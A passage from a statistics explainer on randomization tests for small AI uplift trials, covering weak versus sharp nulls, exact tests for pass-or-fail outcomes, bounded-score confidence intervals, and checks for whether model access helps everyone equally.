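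For the eight-person trial, *m* = 4 and *Q* = 622. A difference of 8 gives *t* = 8/√(494/12) = 1.25, and the same nine of the 70 assignments are at least as extreme. The p-value stays at 0.129, even though one arm's standard deviation is about ten times the other's.

So a researcher who fixes equal arm sizes gets the large-sample protection for the weak null without studentizing. If the arm sizes are unequal, *s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₀²/*n*₀ is no longer a function of *d* alone, and the studentized and unstudentized tests can give different p-values. Studentizing by default is then safer than first checking whether the spreads differ, since a small trial can easily miss a difference that matters.

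### Pass-or-fail results: an exact answer

These results are for large samples, and many uplift trials are small. In November 2026, Sudijono and colleagues proved that for pass-or-fail outcomes the plain randomization test is exactly valid for the weak null at any sample size in three balanced designs: equal arms, matched pairs, and a fair coin flip for each person. The two-sided test is valid for the hypothesis that the average effect is zero, and the one-sided test is valid for the broader hypothesis that it is zero or negative, at any significance threshold up to 0.5.

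The coin-flip design shows why. Give the AI arm a point for each of its members who passes and each comparison member who fails, and take away a point for each of its members who fails and each comparison member who passes. The total, divided by *n*, is the statistic that Sudijono and colleagues use for coin flips. Four kinds of people contribute to it:

- Someone who would pass either way adds a point in the AI arm and costs a point in the comparison arm.
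- Someone who would fail either way does the reverse.
- Someone who passes only with the model adds a point in either arm.
- Someone who passes only without the model costs a point in either arm.

When the weak null is true, the model helps as many people as it harms, so their fixed points cancel. The only randomness comes from the people whom access does not affect, who each contribute +1 or −1 on a coin flip. Under the sharp null, all *n* people are coin flips. A sum of more flips is more likely to fall far from zero, so the p-value computed under the sharp null is, if anything, too large.

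Suppose eight people take part, and the model helps two, harms two and leaves four unaffected. The real total can't exceed 4. Eight coin flips, each counted as +1 or −1, total 4 or more with probability 37/256, or 0.145, so the test can't reject at the 5% level.

The proof for equal arms uses a similar idea but needs a longer counting argument. Holding the total number of passes fixed, Sudijono and colleagues show that the true distribution of passes between the arms is less spread out than the one used in Fisher's exact test.

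With equal arms, this result means that a small one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is evidence that the model raised the pass rate among the participants, not merely that it changed someone's result. The same is true of McNemar's test with matched pairs. An older exact method, which Chiba and then Rigdon and Hudgens developed, computes a p-value for every set of individual effects that fits the data and averages to zero, then keeps the largest. A single Fisher's exact test is never less powerful than this method. Sudijono and colleagues found it far more powerful in simulations with pass rates near zero and a 5-point gain. Low pass rates are common in trials of novices.

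The theorem needs exact balance, so a split of 77 and 76 falls just outside it. For unequal arms, Sudijono and colleagues proved that doubling the one-sided p-value is enough. If Fisher's exact test gives 0.02 in a trial with twice as many people in one arm, 0.04 is a valid p-value for the hypothesis that average uplift is zero or negative. (A two-sided claim needs four times the smaller one-sided p-value.)

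The proof of the doubling rule is short. Let *q* be the probability that a random assignment leads to a false rejection at level α. The probability that two independent draws both do so is *q*². Sudijono and colleagues show that in any pair of assignments, at least one counts as "at least as extreme" when judged from the other, after a relabelling that swaps helped people with harmed ones. At most a share α of all draws count as that extreme when judged from an assignment that leads to rejection. So *q*² is at most 2α*q*, and *q* is at most 2α.

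The factor of two is a worst case, and they expect it can be reduced. Large trials with pass-or-fail outcomes don't need it, because the pass rate fixes the variance. If the average effect is zero, both conditions have the same pass rate and so the same variance, and the swapped arm sizes do no harm. This doesn't carry over to threshold hypotheses such as "uplift is at least 10 percentage points", because the two pass rates then differ, and the variances generally differ too.

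### Six people with partial credit

The exact result fails as soon as outcomes can take a third value. Sudijono and colleagues give an example with six people, three in each arm, who can score 0, ½ or 1:

| Person | Score without AI | Score with AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | ½ | +½ |
| 4 | 0 | ½ | +½ |
| 5 | 1 | ½ | −½ |
| 6 | 1 | ½ | −½ |

The effects add up to zero, so the weak null is true. There are 20 possible assignments. Suppose the draw puts persons 3, 5 and 6 in the AI arm. They all score ½, and persons 1, 2 and 4 all score 0 without the model. Because the AI arm holds the three highest observed scores, no other assignment gives as large a difference, and the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. The same happens when persons 4, 5 and 6 are in the AI arm. None of the other 18 assignments leads to a rejection, since each either leaves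 someone with a full mark in the comparison arm or puts someone who scores 0 in the AI arm. The test therefore rejects a true weak null in 2 of the 20 assignments, a false-positive rate of 10% at the 5% level.

Persons 3 and 4 cause the problem. When persons 3, 5 and 6 are in the AI arm, person 4 scores 0 without the model. An analyst who assumes the sharp null fills in 0 as person 4's score with the model too. But person 4 would have scored ½ with the model, so swapping persons 3 and 4 would have given the same difference. With the true scores, a difference of ½ in favour of the AI arm therefore arises in two of the 20 possible assignments, but in the reference distribution it arises in only one of the 20.

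Studentizing doesn't help. The arms are equal, so *t* puts the assignments in the same order as *d* does and the p-value is still 1/20. (Here both arms have no spread at all, so *t* is infinite, which ranks it first just the same.)

Six people is an extreme case, and with arms of equal size the error shrinks as trials grow. But the example shows that equal arms don't always make the test exact for average effects on graded scores. In a small trial that scores protocols with partial credit, the test is exact for the sharp null but only approximate for the average effect.

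### How skew delays the large-sample guarantee

Wu and Ding's conditions for a large enough sample limit how extreme the scores can be. As *n* grows, the largest squared distance of any person's score from the mean must become a vanishing fraction of *n*. For the studentized test, the average fourth power of the distances from the mean must also stay bounded. Skewed scores need a larger sample to come close to meeting conditions like these, and a trial of a hard task can be far from meeting them.

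In a hypothetical trial, 150 people would score around 10 without the model, with a standard deviation of 1. Access to the model lowers the scores of 149 of them by one item each, because it wastes a little of their time, and raises the remaining person's score by 149 items, so the average effect is exactly zero. If 50 people are randomly given the model, there is a two-in-three chance that the exceptional person isn't among them. The AI arm then scores about one item worse on average, almost six standard errors below zero, and the studentized test rejects the hypothesis of zero average effect. Its false-positive rate is about 67%.

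With ten times as many people, ten of them exceptional, the rate is still about 10%, because the test rejects whenever at most one of the ten gets the model. The number of participants matters less than the number of people whose results largely determine the average.

No choice of statistic can fix this, because if the exceptional person is in the comparison arm, the data contain no sign that such a gain was possible. The direction of the error is also bad for safety work, since the trial would suggest that the model makes people perform worse.

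### What a known range can buy

An analyst does not need large-sample theory if scores have a known minimum and maximum, because these bounds limit how much any unseen person could change the average. Two papers from 2026 use this to build confidence intervals for the average effect that are valid at any sample size.

Freidling (2026), in *Randomization Inference with Concentration Inequalities*, starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 bound on how far an average of independent, bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. For scores between *a* and *b*, and a fair coin flip for each person, the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

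2(*b* − *a*) × √(ln 40 / (2*n*)).

The estimate uses scores measured from the midpoint of the range, which gives the shortest interval of this type. With 150 people and a scale from 0 to 100, the margin is 22 points. Reducing it to 10 points requires about 740 people.

When a trial fixes the arm sizes, the assignments are not independent, because putting one person in the AI arm makes it less likely that the next will join them. Sandoval, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *On Nonasymptotic Confidence Intervals for Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, exploit that dependence. If a share π of participants get the model, and 1/π is a whole number, their margin is

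(*b* − *a*) × √(2 ln 40 / (*n*π)).

For 150 people, that is 31 points with equal arms and 38 points if only a third get the model. Earlier intervals of this kind used π² instead of π, which made them about three times as wide when one person in ten got the model.

These margins are wider than those of the ordinary normal interval because they guarantee coverage. For a pass-or-fail outcome with pass rates near 20%, the normal interval for two arms of 75 has a margin of about 13 points. Freidling also gives intervals whose main term uses the estimated variance instead of the full range. These can be shorter when the scores vary little, but they include an extra term to account for estimating the variance, which shrinks only as the trial grows.

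For pass-or-fail outcomes, Sudijono and colleagues found tests based on these inequalities clearly less powerful than the plain randomization test, so there is little reason to use them for such outcomes. They make the most sense for graded scores in trials with several hundred people, or as a check on a normal interval when skew makes it doubtful. They need a real limit on the score, such as a marking scale or the time allowed for the task. In the example of the exceptional person, any realistic range would have to reach about 160 items, and the interval would be too wide to be useful.

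### Fisher and Neyman on which hypothesis matters

In 1935, when the method was still new, Neyman and Fisher argued about which null to test after Neyman read a paper on agricultural experiments to the Royal Statistical Society. Sabbaghi and Rubin (2014) reconstruct the argument and check the mathematics in *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences*.

In a Latin square, each treatment appears once in every row and every column of a field. Neyman argued that Fisher's standard test would tend to find differences too often in this design if the treatments had the same average yield but different effects on different plots. He thought a farmer had no reason to care whether two varieties reacted a little differently to local soil, only whether they would "give equal or different yields" over a larger field.

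Fisher replied that Neyman had misunderstood the test's purpose, and that it was a sound test of the hypothesis that the treatments made no difference to any plot. Fisher allowed that Neyman's question might be more important, but added, "I am not going to argue that point." Fisher also said, correctly, that Neyman had made an error in the appendix. Neyman had left out the way treatment effects vary between rows and columns. With the correct formula, the comparison Neyman relied on can go in either direction, and Sabbaghi and Rubin show that it doesn't determine the false-positive rate anyway.

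Neyman's proof failed, but the general worry was justified, as the trial with 50 and 100 people shows. Neyman and Fisher never reconciled. Sabbaghi and Rubin think the quarrel did lasting damage by turning statisticians away from potential outcomes and towards linear models whose assumptions hid the disagreement.

Later statisticians split along similar lines. Oscar Kempthorne wrote in 1952 that Fisher's hypothesis suits basic research, which aims to discover that a treatment affects some plots differently and find out why, while Neyman's suits practical questions about a particular batch of material. David Cox argued in 1958 that if effects vary substantially from unit to unit, the average may not be much use until someone has explained the variation.

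Neyman's question is usually more relevant to a decision about releasing a model, since thresholds for uplift refer to averages. An analyst can address both his question and Fisher's with the studentized test, whose single p-value is exact for Fisher's and approximate for Neyman's. Cox's objection is harder to meet, because an average effect of zero doesn't show that a model is safe. If a model misleads twenty people and enables twenty others to do something dangerous, the effects may cancel out in the average.

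## Checking whether one constant effect fits the data

Studentizing protects a conclusion about average uplift when the arms differ in spread, but that difference is also evidence about how the model affects people. If access adds the same number of items to everyone's score, it shifts the whole distribution without changing its spread. A large gap between the arms' variances is therefore evidence against a constant effect, and it suggests that a single figure, such as "8 more items", describes few participants well.

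In the notation of Neyman's formula, the variance of everyone's scores with the model is

*S*₁² = *S*₀² + *S*τ² + 2 Cov(*Y*(0), τ),

where *S*τ² is the variance of the individual effects τ, and the last term is twice the covariance between people's scores without the model and their gains from it. If all the effects are equal, the last two terms are zero and the variances match. If stronger participants gain more, scores spread out. If weaker participants gain more, scores can bunch together.

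The two arms contain different people, so their sample variances will differ somewhat even under a constant effect. In the eight-person trial the variance is 163 in the AI arm and 1.67 in the comparison arm, a ratio of 97.8. The textbook F-test for equal variances gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.002. But the test assumes normally distributed scores, and Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2014) show in *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation* that its p-values can be inaccurate for other distributions, even in large samples.

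A randomization test would avoid the assumption, but it needs a complete table of each participant's outcomes with and without access. The hypothesis that access adds the same amount to everyone is not enough to fill in that table unless we also specify the amount.

### Fisher's test as a posterior predictive check

A posterior predictive check is a standard Bayesian way to test a model that contains unknown quantities. The analyst starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each value of the unknown before the data arrive, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. The analyst then repeatedly draws a value from the posterior, simulates a new dataset from the model with that value, and compares some feature of the simulated data with the same feature of the real data. The posterior predictive p-value is the share of simulations in which that feature is at least as extreme as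 in the real data.

Donald Rubin recognized Fisher's test as a check of this kind in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (1984). Ding and Li (2017), in *Causal Inference*, explain that under the sharp null, the observed scores determine all the unseen ones, so the posterior puts all its probability on one completed table. To simulate a repeat of the trial, the analyst keeps that table and redraws the assignment, as in Fisher's test. For the eight people, both descriptions give 9/70.

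Rubin later called this reading "intellectually pleasing", and Ding and Li remark that its practical advantages aren't obvious when the hypothesis is sharp. It becomes useful when the hypothesis leaves something open, such as the size of a constant effect. The procedure is then:

1. Compute the variance ratio in the actual trial.
2. Draw an effect τ from its posterior.
3. Fill in the unseen outcomes by adding τ to each comparison participant's score and subtracting τ from each AI participant's score.
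4. Redraw the assignment by the trial's own rule and read off the scores that people would have had.
5. Compute the variance ratio for this simulated trial, and note whether it is at least as large as the real one.
6. Go back to step 2 several thousand times. The share of simulated ratios that are at least as large is the p-value.

Each drawn effect needs only one redraw of the treatment assignment, because averaging the single comparisons over many draws gives the same answer as running a full randomization test for every drawn effect and averaging the p-values. *Posterior Predictive p-values with Fisher Randomization Tests in Noncompliance Settings* (Forastiere, Mealli and Miratrix, 2015) uses the same shortcut when it is unknown who would have followed their assignment.

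### Eight people and an unknown effect

For a given value of the effect, the check is an ordinary randomization test, and the analyst can count the assignments by hand. Adding a constant to every score in an arm doesn't change the arm's variance, so the analyst can compute every variance ratio using only the filled-in no-AI scores.

| Assumed effect | AI arm's filled-in scores without AI | Assignments with a ratio of 97.8 or more | One-sided p-value |
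|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 6, 9, 30 | 2 of 70 | 0.029 |
| 4 | −3, 2, 5, 26 | 6 of 70 | 0.086 |
| 8 | −7, −2, 1, 22 | 1 of 70 | 0.014 |

The ratio is very large only when the comparison arm gets four people with nearly equal scores. If the effect is 4, persons F and G would have scored 2 and 5 without the model, the same as persons A and D. Four assignments then put the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the comparison arm, and two more put scores there that are even closer together, {2, 2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5, 5}. If the effect is 8, the assignment that comes closest to the actual one puts {1, 2, 3, 4} in the comparison arm, and its ratio of 96.2 is just below the observed ratio.

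An analyst who assumes the constant effect equals the observed difference of 8 items gets a p-value of 0.014. But the standard error of that difference is 6.4 items, so the data can hardly distinguish an effect of 8 from an effect of 4, for which the p-value is six times as large. Treating the estimate as the true effect therefore makes the evidence against a constant effect look stronger than it is. The analyst has to allow for this uncertainty by either averaging the p-values over the posterior or taking the largest one.

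### Building the likelihood from the assignment

Averaging requires a posterior, and the usual ways of getting one rely on assumptions that the randomization test avoids. Ding and Li's example models the scores without treatment as normally distributed around a regression line. In *Robust Bayesian Inference of Causal Effects via Randomization Distributions* (November 2025), Huch, Feinberg and Dempsey propose Bayesian randomization inference, which uses a posterior that depends on the random assignment instead.

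A Bayesian analysis needs a likelihood, which is the probability of the data for each possible value of the unknown. Huch and colleagues hold the observed scores fixed and summarize the assignment in one statistic, such as the difference in means. For each candidate effect, the analyst completes the table, redraws the assignment, and finds how probable the observed value of the statistic is. Then

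posterior(τ) ∝ prior(τ) × Pr(observed statistic | τ, observed scores),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The reference distribution that a randomization test would use for the effect τ supplies the second factor. The analyst has to describe how access changes a person's score, but not how the scores themselves are distributed.

This recipe can fail when applied literally to a difference in means. For almost any effect τ in the eight-person trial, only the actual assignment gives a difference of exactly 8. The likelihood is then 1/70 for all of those effects, so it doesn't help the analyst choose among them. Huch and colleagues suggest using a rank sum, replacing the reference distribution with a smooth normal curve, letting the effect include some randomness, or counting every redraw that lands close to the observed value.

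The last of these is easy to do by hand. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to effects of 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 items, and the analyst counts differences from 7 to 9 as close to 8.

| Assumed effect | Redraws with a difference from 7 to 9 | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 of 70 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 13 of 70 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 6 of 70 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 10 of 70 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 9 of 70 | 0.18 |

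Surprisingly, the assumed effect that equals the observed difference gets the least support. Person H's score is so extreme that nearly every redrawn difference falls well above or well below that effect.

The p-value for the variance ratio is 1/70 for effects of 8, 12 and 16. Weighting the five p-values by their posterior probabilities gives an average of 0.036. These p-values count only ratios with the larger variance in the AI arm. Huch and colleagues divide the larger variance by the smaller, regardless of arm. In this trial, that doubles every p-value and raises the weighted average to 0.072. A prior of five equally likely effects is crude, and putting more weight near 4 would raise the result.

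The prior has less influence in larger trials. Huch and colleagues prove that as a trial grows, the posterior approaches a normal curve, centred near the difference in means if that is the statistic and the model assumes a constant effect. This centre is right for the average effect even if individual effects vary, but the curve's width can be wrong when the arms differ in both size and spread. This is because the posterior, like the plain randomization test, in effect divides each arm's variance by the other arm's size. If such a trial fails the variance check, the posterior's intervals may therefore be too wide or too narrow.

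### The fast-food menu experiment

Huch and colleagues tried the method on pooled data from two earlier trials of the same design, in which 1,743 UK adults ordered a meal from a virtual fast-food restaurant. The original researchers randomly varied two features of the menu. The reanalysis concentrates on one of them, the share of lower-calorie options, which was either 25% or 75%. People offered the 75% menu ordered 71 fewer calories on average.

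In a randomization test, none of 100,000 redraws of the random assignment gave a difference as large as 71 calories in either direction, which is strong evidence that the menu changed at least one person's order. Huch and colleagues then fitted a constant effect, using a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 100 calories, and checked the fit in two ways.

They first tested whether the effect depended on any measured characteristic of the participants, such as education or how often they ate fast food. For each characteristic, they checked whether its relationship to calories ordered differed between the two groups. The smallest of the ten p-values was 0.09, which is unremarkable for ten tests.

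The variance check, by contrast, found strong evidence that the menu affected people differently, which a search for differences between measured subgroups would have missed. The larger variance was about 1.6 times the smaller, with orders from the healthier menu varying more. A ratio of 1.6 would be unremarkable in a trial of 20 people, but this trial had 1,743. Huch and colleagues drew 20,000 effects from the posterior and simulated a trial for each, and none of the simulated trials had a ratio above 1.6.

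They next replaced the constant effect with a model in which a person who would order *y*₀ calories from the ordinary menu orders, from the healthier one, an amount drawn from

Normal(α + β*y*₀, σ²).

The average effect now depends on *y*₀ unless β is 1, and people with the same *y*₀ can respond differently if σ is above 0. The variance with the healthier menu is β² Var(*y*₀) + σ², which can be larger or smaller than the variance without it.

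Huch and colleagues checked this model against five features of the orders from the healthier menu:

| Feature | Posterior p-value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.49 |
| Standard deviation | 0.50 |
| Third moment (skewness) | 0.03 |
| Fourth moment (heaviness of the tails) | 0.05 |
| Fifth moment | 0.19 |

The model matches the distribution's mean and spread but not its third and fourth moments, so its shape is still wrong. A more flexible model, in which a person's expected order rises with *y*₀ along a curve, gave p-values between 0.39 and 0.55 on all five.

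Those reassuring numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The second model was fitted to the mean and standard deviation, so simulated trials were almost certain to match them, and p-values near one half for those two statistics provide little evidence that the model is right. Only the last three checks on that model were informative. The final model was fitted to all five features and then tested on the same five, which shows that it was flexible enough to reproduce them but not that it is right.

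The final model indicates that the healthier menu lowered calories for people who would otherwise have ordered about 840 to 1,050, which is close to the average. For most other people, the intervals for the effect include zero. This finding is more useful than an average effect of 71 calories, but it depends on the model more than the failed variance check does. Nobody ordered from both menus, so the data don't show which people given one menu correspond to which people given the other. Huch and colleagues assumed the link was a rising curve with normally distributed scatter around it.

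In an uplift trial, an analyst could use the same sequence of models to examine whether access mainly helps people who were already capable. The variance check could show that the gains are uneven, but identifying who gained would require either assumptions like the rising curve or a measure of skill taken before the trial.

### Taking the largest p-value instead

Ding and colleagues deal with the unknown effect without a prior. They run the randomization test for every effect in a confidence interval and keep the largest p-value, plus a small correction:

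*p*γ = max *p*(τ) + γ, over all τ in a 1 − γ confidence interval.

They use γ = 0.001, which gives a 99.9% confidence interval. The approach comes from Berger and Boos (1994) and is valid when the effect is constant. The interval then misses the true effect with probability at most γ. If the interval contains the true effect, the maximum p-value over the interval is at least the p-value for the true effect, so *p*γ can be α or less only if that p-value is α − γ or less. This happens with probability at most α − γ. These two probabilities add up to α, so the false-positive rate is at most α.

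For the eight people, an exact 99.9% interval would include every possible effect, because with 70 assignments the p-value can't fall below 1/70. The p-value is largest at an effect of 3, where seven assignments give a variance ratio of at least 97.8, so the maximum is 7/70, or 0.100. It needs no correction here because the search covers every possible effect. Plugging in the observed difference gave 0.014 and averaging gave 0.036, so both of those methods put the result below 0.05, while the maximum does not. With so few people, the maximum is the safest of the three to report, since it needs no prior and its guarantee holds at any sample size.

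Ding and colleagues consider several statistics besides the variance ratio, and use a shifted Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic in their simulations. To calculate it, the analyst shifts one arm's scores by the observed difference in means, so that both arms have the same average, then compares the share of people in each arm at or below each possible score and takes the largest gap. This statistic can detect differences in the shape of the score distributions even when their variances are equal.

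Their simulations show how badly plugging in an estimate can go. With 100 people, a truly constant effect and a nominal 5% threshold, the rejection rates were:

| Shape of the scores | Plugging in the estimate | Maximum over the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Exponential (skewed) | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Log-normal (very skewed) | 15.1% | 4.5% |

Even with 1,000 people, the plug-in test rejected 7% to 8% of the time for the two skewed shapes, so it is a poor choice for uplift trials of hard tasks. Taking the maximum p-value instead can give a result close to the p-value for the true effect. In one simulated trial of 200 people with exponential scores, the p-value was 0.16 for the true effect, 0.09 for the estimated effect and 0.17 for the maximum.

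Ding and colleagues also applied the test to a randomized evaluation of Head Start, the US preschool programme, using vocabulary scores for 3,586 children. The test rejected a constant effect with a p-value of 0.033, or 0.005 after adjustment for the children's background. They then allowed the effect to differ by age, by whether the child was learning two languages, and by earlier academic skill. The p-value was still 0.003, so those subgroups did not account for all the variation.

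### Reading a posterior predictive p-value

When the hypothesis is true, a randomization p-value for a fixed effect is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Posterior predictive p-values generally lack this property. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) notes that they tend to cluster around one half even when the model is correct. The usual explanation is that the analyst uses the same data to fit and test the model, so the simulated data resemble the real data too closely.

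*Asymptotically well-calibrated Bayesian p-value using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic* (2025) describes these p-values as conservative for many statistics, so false alarms are rarer than the threshold suggests and real failures are harder to detect. A p-value of 0.15 may therefore be stronger evidence of a poor fit than it looks. However, Forastiere and colleagues cite a 1994 result by Xiao-Li Meng that the false-positive rate, averaged over the prior, can exceed the threshold, up to a maximum of twice its value. Meng expected the rate to come near that limit only rarely.

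This hardly affects the conclusion about the constant effect in the menu experiment, because none of the 20,000 simulated ratios reached the observed ratio. It is a serious problem for the eight people, because doubling 0.036 would take it above 0.05 and change the conclusion.

In their Bayesian randomization inference, Huch and colleagues use the actual assignment to determine which outcome they see for each person, then treat that assignment as random when they compute the likelihood. They acknowledge that this double use makes the analysis only approximately Bayesian. In their simulations with five people per arm, 95% intervals contained the true effect between 96% and 98% of the time. Coverage fell to about 95% when the simulation supplied a statistic from a fresh, independent assignment, which no real trial can do. The excess also disappeared with 200 people per arm. The usual interval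 for a difference in means did worse with five people per arm, containing the true effect only 88% of the time, although the Bayesian methods had the benefit of a correct prior.

Statisticians have two main ways to recalibrate the p-values. Hjort (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, simulates many datasets from the prior and the model, runs the check on each, and finds where the real p-value ranks among the simulated ones. The rank is uniform if the model is true. This method requires a simulation inside a simulation and a model that can generate complete datasets. Bayesian randomization inference is designed to work without such a model, so the analyst would need to add one for the scores.

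The other way is to fit the model to some participants and test it on the rest. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) explains that checking against data not used in the fit restores calibration under standard conditions. A large trial has enough participants for this, but a small one usually doesn't. If the analyst held out two people from each arm of the eight-person trial, there would be only six ways to assign those four, so no p-value could fall below 1/6.

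### Varying effects that leave the variances equal

Passing the variance check doesn't establish a constant effect. Suppose four people would score 2, 4, 6 and 8 without the model and 10, 8, 6 and 4 with it. The effects are +8, +4, 0 and −4, yet both sets of scores have the same variance. People who score lower without the model gain more from it, so the covariance term in the formula at the start of this section is negative and exactly cancels the variance of the effects.

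A better test statistic wouldn't reveal the variation here, because the scores with the model are 4, 6, 8 and 10, the same scores a constant gain of 2 would produce. Recruiting more people like these four wouldn't help either, since the two arms would look the same whether the effect is constant or varies. Ding and colleagues doubt that large variation would often be this well hidden in practice. But it is at least conceivable in an uplift trial, because a model might bring novices up to a competent level while distracting people who already had a good method.

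Much more often, the trial is too small. Ding and colleagues simulated normally distributed scores with varying treatment effects that made the standard deviation 1.5 times as large in the treated arm as in the control arm. Their test detected the variation 23% of the time with 100 people and 93% with 400. For log-normal scores with a similar pattern of effects, the rates were 19% and 71%. The variance ratio is a more powerful statistic when scores are normally distributed, but in skewed data one or two extreme scores can dominate it.

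In Anthropic's 2025 bioweapons-planning trial, the reported spreads were the same for people with Claude Opus 4 and people with only the internet. If those are standard deviations, the variance ratio is 1, as expected under a constant effect. But this is weak evidence that Opus 4 helped everyone by a similar amount, because the trial had only nine people per arm. Even if Opus 4 had made the true standard deviation 1.5 times as large, a one-sided F-test would have detected the difference only about 28% of the time, assuming normally distributed scores.

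### Raw scores or logarithms

An effect can be constant on one scale and vary on another. Sabbaghi and Rubin repeat an example from Kempthorne in which a treatment adds 5 to the square root of every outcome. For units that would yield 25, 64 and 100 without treatment, the measured outcome rises by 75, 105 and 125.

The eight-person trial is just as sensitive to the choice of scale. Taking logarithms, so that a constant effect multiplies every score by the same factor, reduces the variance ratio from 97.8 to 12.7. The observed difference in mean logarithms corresponds to a factor of about 1.9. Under that assumed factor, 12 of the 70 assignments give a ratio at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.171. The same test on raw scores, with an assumed effect of 8 items, gave 0.014. The eight results therefore look like strong evidence against a constant additive effect but weak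 evidence against a constant multiplicative one.

Rescaling the scores can often remove the variation completely. Ding and colleagues prove a theorem that David Cox had credited to G. E. H. Reuter, whose proof was lost. Suppose scores vary continuously and, at every score, a smaller share of people fall at or below it with the treatment than without. Then some increasing transformation of the scores makes the two distributions identical except for a constant shift. No such transformation exists if the treatment lowers the bottom scores and raises the top ones. In the eight-person trial, the AI arm has both the lowest and the highest score, which hints at a difference that rescaling can't remove, but four people per arm are far too few to establish it.

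Analysts should therefore choose in advance to run the check on the scale that the decision will use. If the danger threshold is a number of extra items or percentage points, they should use the raw scale. Anthropic stated its threshold for the planning trial as a ratio of 2.8, so a check on the log scale would have suited that decision better.

Rescaling pass-or-fail results does not make the hypothesis more plausible, because an effect that is the same for everyone can still only mean that access changed nobody's result, turned every failure into a pass, or turned every pass into a failure. A similar problem arises when many people score zero. Ding and colleagues describe a welfare programme in which about half the participants earned nothing, and call it nonsensical to suppose that the programme raised everyone's earnings by the same number of dollars. In a trial where most novices fail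 the task, unequal variances mainly reflect unequal pass rates, so the variance check adds little to comparing pass rates directly.

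## Estimating effects that differ from person to person

A failed variance check shows that the effect isn't the same for everyone, but it doesn't provide a better estimate. Randomization tests can provide one by starting with the assumption of a constant effect and then dropping that assumption.

### Keeping the effects the test does not reject

The analyst can test any constant effect, not only zero. To test an effect of τ, they fill in the table as in the variance check, by subtracting τ from every score in the AI arm, and then run the usual test. The values of τ that the test doesn't reject at the 5% level form a 95% confidence interval, a method called inverting the test. If the effect is constant, the interval misses it only when the test wrongly rejects the true value, which happens at most 5% of the time.

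The eight-person trial is small enough that its test can be inverted by hand. A redraw that swaps one person from each arm gives a difference in means at least as large as the actual one whenever τ is at least the gap between their original scores, treated minus control. The smallest gap is 1 − 5 = −4, from swapping person E with person D. Swaps of several people depend on the average gap, which can't be smaller than −4. For any τ below −4, the actual assignment is the most extreme, with a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. At −4 the p-value rises to 2/70, or 0.029, which exceeds the 2.5% allowed for each side, so the lower limit is −4. By the same argument, the upper limit is the largest gap, 30 − 2 = 28.

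The interval from −4 to 28 items is very wide, and most of it is impossible. Subtracting a constant gain of 8 from person E's score of 1 gives −7 items. Any constant gain above 1 would also make E's score negative, and any constant loss above 2 would do the same to person A, who scored 2. Only constant effects from −2 to 1 are possible, which excludes the observed difference of 8. A maximum score also limits the possible effects, because access can't add 8 points for someone who already has 95 out of 100.

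### Effects that multiply or grow with ability

A sharp hypothesis only has to determine each unseen score, so the effect can follow other formulas:

| Effect of access | Score with the model | Filled-in score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a constant | *Y*(0) + τ | *Y*(1) − τ |
| Multiplies by a constant | θ*Y*(0) | *Y*(1)/θ |
| Grows with ability | α + β*Y*(0), with β > 1 | (*Y*(1) − α)/β |

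The multiplicative model never produces a negative score. Inverting the test of mean logarithms gives a 95% interval for θ from 1/5 to 15, so access might have cut everyone's score by 80% or multiplied it by 15. Because zero times anything is zero, the model can't describe a hard task on which novices would score zero without access but above zero with it.

In the third model, the gain is α + (β − 1)*Y*(0), which is larger for people who would have done better without access. With α = −5 and β = 3, person A would fall from 2 to 1 with access, while person D would rise from 5 to 10. The AI arm's filled-in scores are 2, 3.7, 4.7 and 11.7, all of which are possible. The difference in means is then at least as large as the actual one in 20 of the 70 assignments, so the p-value is 0.286 and the test doesn't reject this pair of values.

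In the menu experiment, Huch and colleagues used a version of this model with random scatter. Without the scatter, each pair of α and β is a sharp hypothesis, and the analyst keeps the pairs that the test doesn't reject, which form a region instead of an interval. A difference in means separates α from β poorly because a higher α can offset a lower β, so the test statistic should also respond to the spread of outcomes. The region can be trusted only as far as the formula can, and data from eight people are too few to show which formula is right.

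### From "no change" to "nobody gained more than δ"

In *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null*, Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021) proved that many one-sided randomization tests of "everyone gained exactly δ" are also valid for "nobody gained more than δ". This broader hypothesis doesn't specify each person's effect, so some people may have gained less than δ and others may have done worse with the model than without it.

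One sufficient condition is that the statistic never decreases when a score in the AI arm increases or a score in the comparison arm decreases. The difference in means and the rank sum both meet this condition. Welch's *t* does not, because increasing one extreme score can decrease it, though this causes no problem in a balanced two-arm trial.

For the difference in means, the proof compares two tables. The first lists everyone's true score without the model, and a test using it would be exact. The analyst builds the second by subtracting δ from each score in the AI arm. If nobody gained more than δ, this removes at least as much as each person gained, so the AI arm's filled-in scores are at or below the true ones.

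Moving from the true table to the analyst's therefore lowers some scores, all in the actual AI arm. The actual difference in means falls by the full amount. If a redraw moves some of the people with lowered scores to the comparison arm, its difference falls by less, or even rises. Every redrawn difference that is at least as large as the actual one in the true table also is in the analyst's table, so the analyst's p-value is at least as large as the exact one.

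So the p-value of 0.129 from the eight-person trial is also valid for the hypothesis that access helped nobody but may have harmed some people. A small one-sided p-value from such a test supports the claim that at least one person gained, not just that someone's result changed. The lower confidence limit for a constant effect is also a lower confidence limit for the largest individual gain, even if effects vary.

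### Counting the people who gained

Caughey and colleagues test hypotheses such as "at most one person gained more than δ". The analyst doesn't know who that person is or how large their gain was, and so assumes the worst case for the test, in which the top scorer in the AI arm would have come last without the model. If the test still rejects the hypothesis, the analyst concludes that at least two people gained more than δ.

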